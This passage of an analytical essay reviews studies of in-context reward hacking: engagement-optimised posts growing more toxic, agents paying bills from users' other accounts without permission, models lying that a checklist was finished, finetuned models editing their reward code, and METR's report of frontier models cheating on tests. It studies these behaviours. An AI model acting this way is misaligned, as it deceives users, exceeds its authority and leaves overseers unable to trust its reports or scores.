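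The sentence about failure gives the model very little information because it is always the same. A trial ends at the first success, so every attempt that is followed by another has failed. The useful information is in the record of moves and the reflection. Keeping only the record lowered the success rate on Sokoban from 55.9% to 34.8%, whereas keeping only the reflection gave 56.4%. LaMer therefore resembles RL-squared more in its objective and memory than in its use of observed reward.

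For the same reason, its results provide little evidence about pursuit. Training rewarded success, the prompts described success as the model's goal, and the feedback was always accurate, so an evidence agent would behave the same way.

### Improvement with harmful side effects

A flawed score can separate these explanations, because doing the task well and scoring well then require different actions. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, presents experiments on what he calls in-context reward hacking. A model has some stated objective R, such as getting people to engage with its posts on social media, and its work can have a harmful side effect S that the objective leaves out. In-context reward hacking occurs if both are higher at the end of a series of steps than at the beginning:

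R(end) > R(start) and S(end) > S(start)

In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote posts about 100 news stories and then tried to make each post more engaging. GPT-3.5 compared each new post with the previous one, and GPT-4 revised the winner in the next round. Over eleven rounds, the posts became more engaging according to GPT-3.5 and more toxic according to a standard toxicity classifier. Asking GPT-4 for "not toxic" posts reduced the effect but did not remove it. In a repeat with three sizes of Claude 3, larger models produced a stronger effect.

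Pan's definition concerns results rather than motives, and the prompt asked for "a more engaging" post. He attributes the effect of size to larger models following instructions better, which is the compliance explanation. In another of his experiments, GPT-4 received its previous text and a request for a more engaging, memorable or otherwise improved version, with no score or other information about how the text had done. Three language models used as judges still tended to rate the later versions higher on the requested quality. The toxic posts may therefore come largely from repeated requests to go further, rather than from the model learning which posts win.

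Pan also tested models on simulated office and banking tasks in which the software sometimes returned an error. The models often found a way around the errors, but their violations of safety constraints became more severe as errors accumulated. For example, when an account had too little money to pay a bill, a model used another of the user's accounts without permission. An error message indicates that the model's last action failed, though it isn't a score. The model's goal was the user's task, so the danger was that it put completing the task above limits the user hadn't stated.

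A flawed score can also come from the model itself. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studies a language model that writes essays, grades them under a second prompt and revises them in response. Human readers grade the same essays by the same criteria, and the paper counts a significant divergence between the model's grades and theirs as reward hacking. This definition doesn't require anyone to name a side effect in advance, but it leaves the model's motive open, since the model might be following bad advice in good faith.

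### When honesty gets a low score

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, used tasks where the score directly rewards dishonesty. In one, a user has started an expensive experiment and asks the model whether every item on a checklist was finished. The model had left some of its own items unfinished. It earns a reward of 1 if it reports that the list is complete and −1 if it tells the truth. After a low reward, the model sees the number and is prompted to reflect on how it could do better.

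GPT-4o mini never gamed this task in more than 10,000 single attempts, but it did in 2% of trials when its context included rewards and reflection. More capable models gamed the task more often and after fewer reflections, at rates of up to 97%. However, each o1 model was tested in only 32 trials.

A trial contains several attempts, so some increase would occur by chance. But with zero cases in 10,000 attempts, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 0.03%. At that rate, ten independent attempts would produce a case in only 0.3% of trials, so the context must have changed GPT-4o mini's behaviour.

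This is closer to pursuit than the results with accurate scores. The prompt tells the model that its reward comes from a system that favours helpful, harmless and honest answers, and the user warns that they will check for lies. A model that lies after receiving −1 is following the number against both. In one transcript, the model first reports honestly that the work is unfinished, then plans to deceive the user and claims that everything is done. (McKee-Reid and colleagues had already finetuned this copy on earlier tasks that rewarded flattery.)

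However, the experiment always combined the low reward with a request to do better, so the model may have been complying with that request, or it may have taken the low reward as evidence that it had misunderstood the task. In some transcripts the model tries to complete the missing work, although the prompt says it is too late. The only way to earn a high reward was to game the task, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would choose gaming when honest work could also earn one.

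Two further conditions would help distinguish these explanations. One would show the model the reward without asking it to improve, and the other would ask it to improve without showing the reward. If the model lied only when asked to improve, whether or not it saw the reward, compliance would be the better explanation. If it also lied when shown the reward without being asked to improve, imitation and pursuit would remain possible explanations.

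Finetuning can also carry what a model discovers in its context into its weights. McKee-Reid and colleagues collected GPT-4o mini's successful attempts on a series of such tasks, finetuned the model on them, and then tested it on a later task in a single attempt without reflection. In two of three runs, the finetuned model occasionally changed the code that computed its reward, which it never did after training on successes from single attempts. Showing the model its rewards before any finetuning had not produced this behaviour either. The experiment was small and used only one model, but it shows how observed rewards can help a model find a way of gaming the task, and how training on the successful attempts can then make similar behaviour more likely even when no past reward is in the context.

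### Newer models

Pan writes that feedback loops like those in his experiments have since led to misalignment in products, including the chatbot Grok and the coding agent Codex. *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*, a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes increasingly clear cases of leading models trying to cheat on METR's test tasks. A forum user who reposted the report stressed that these models are capable enough to know that their behaviour is deceptive and not what their developers wanted.

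A model can cheat this way without a score in its context, because it can work out what a scorer is likely to check. The o3 checkpoints, for example, acted on beliefs about their grader. But a model that submits a solution it knows its developers don't want isn't using the score merely as evidence of what they want.
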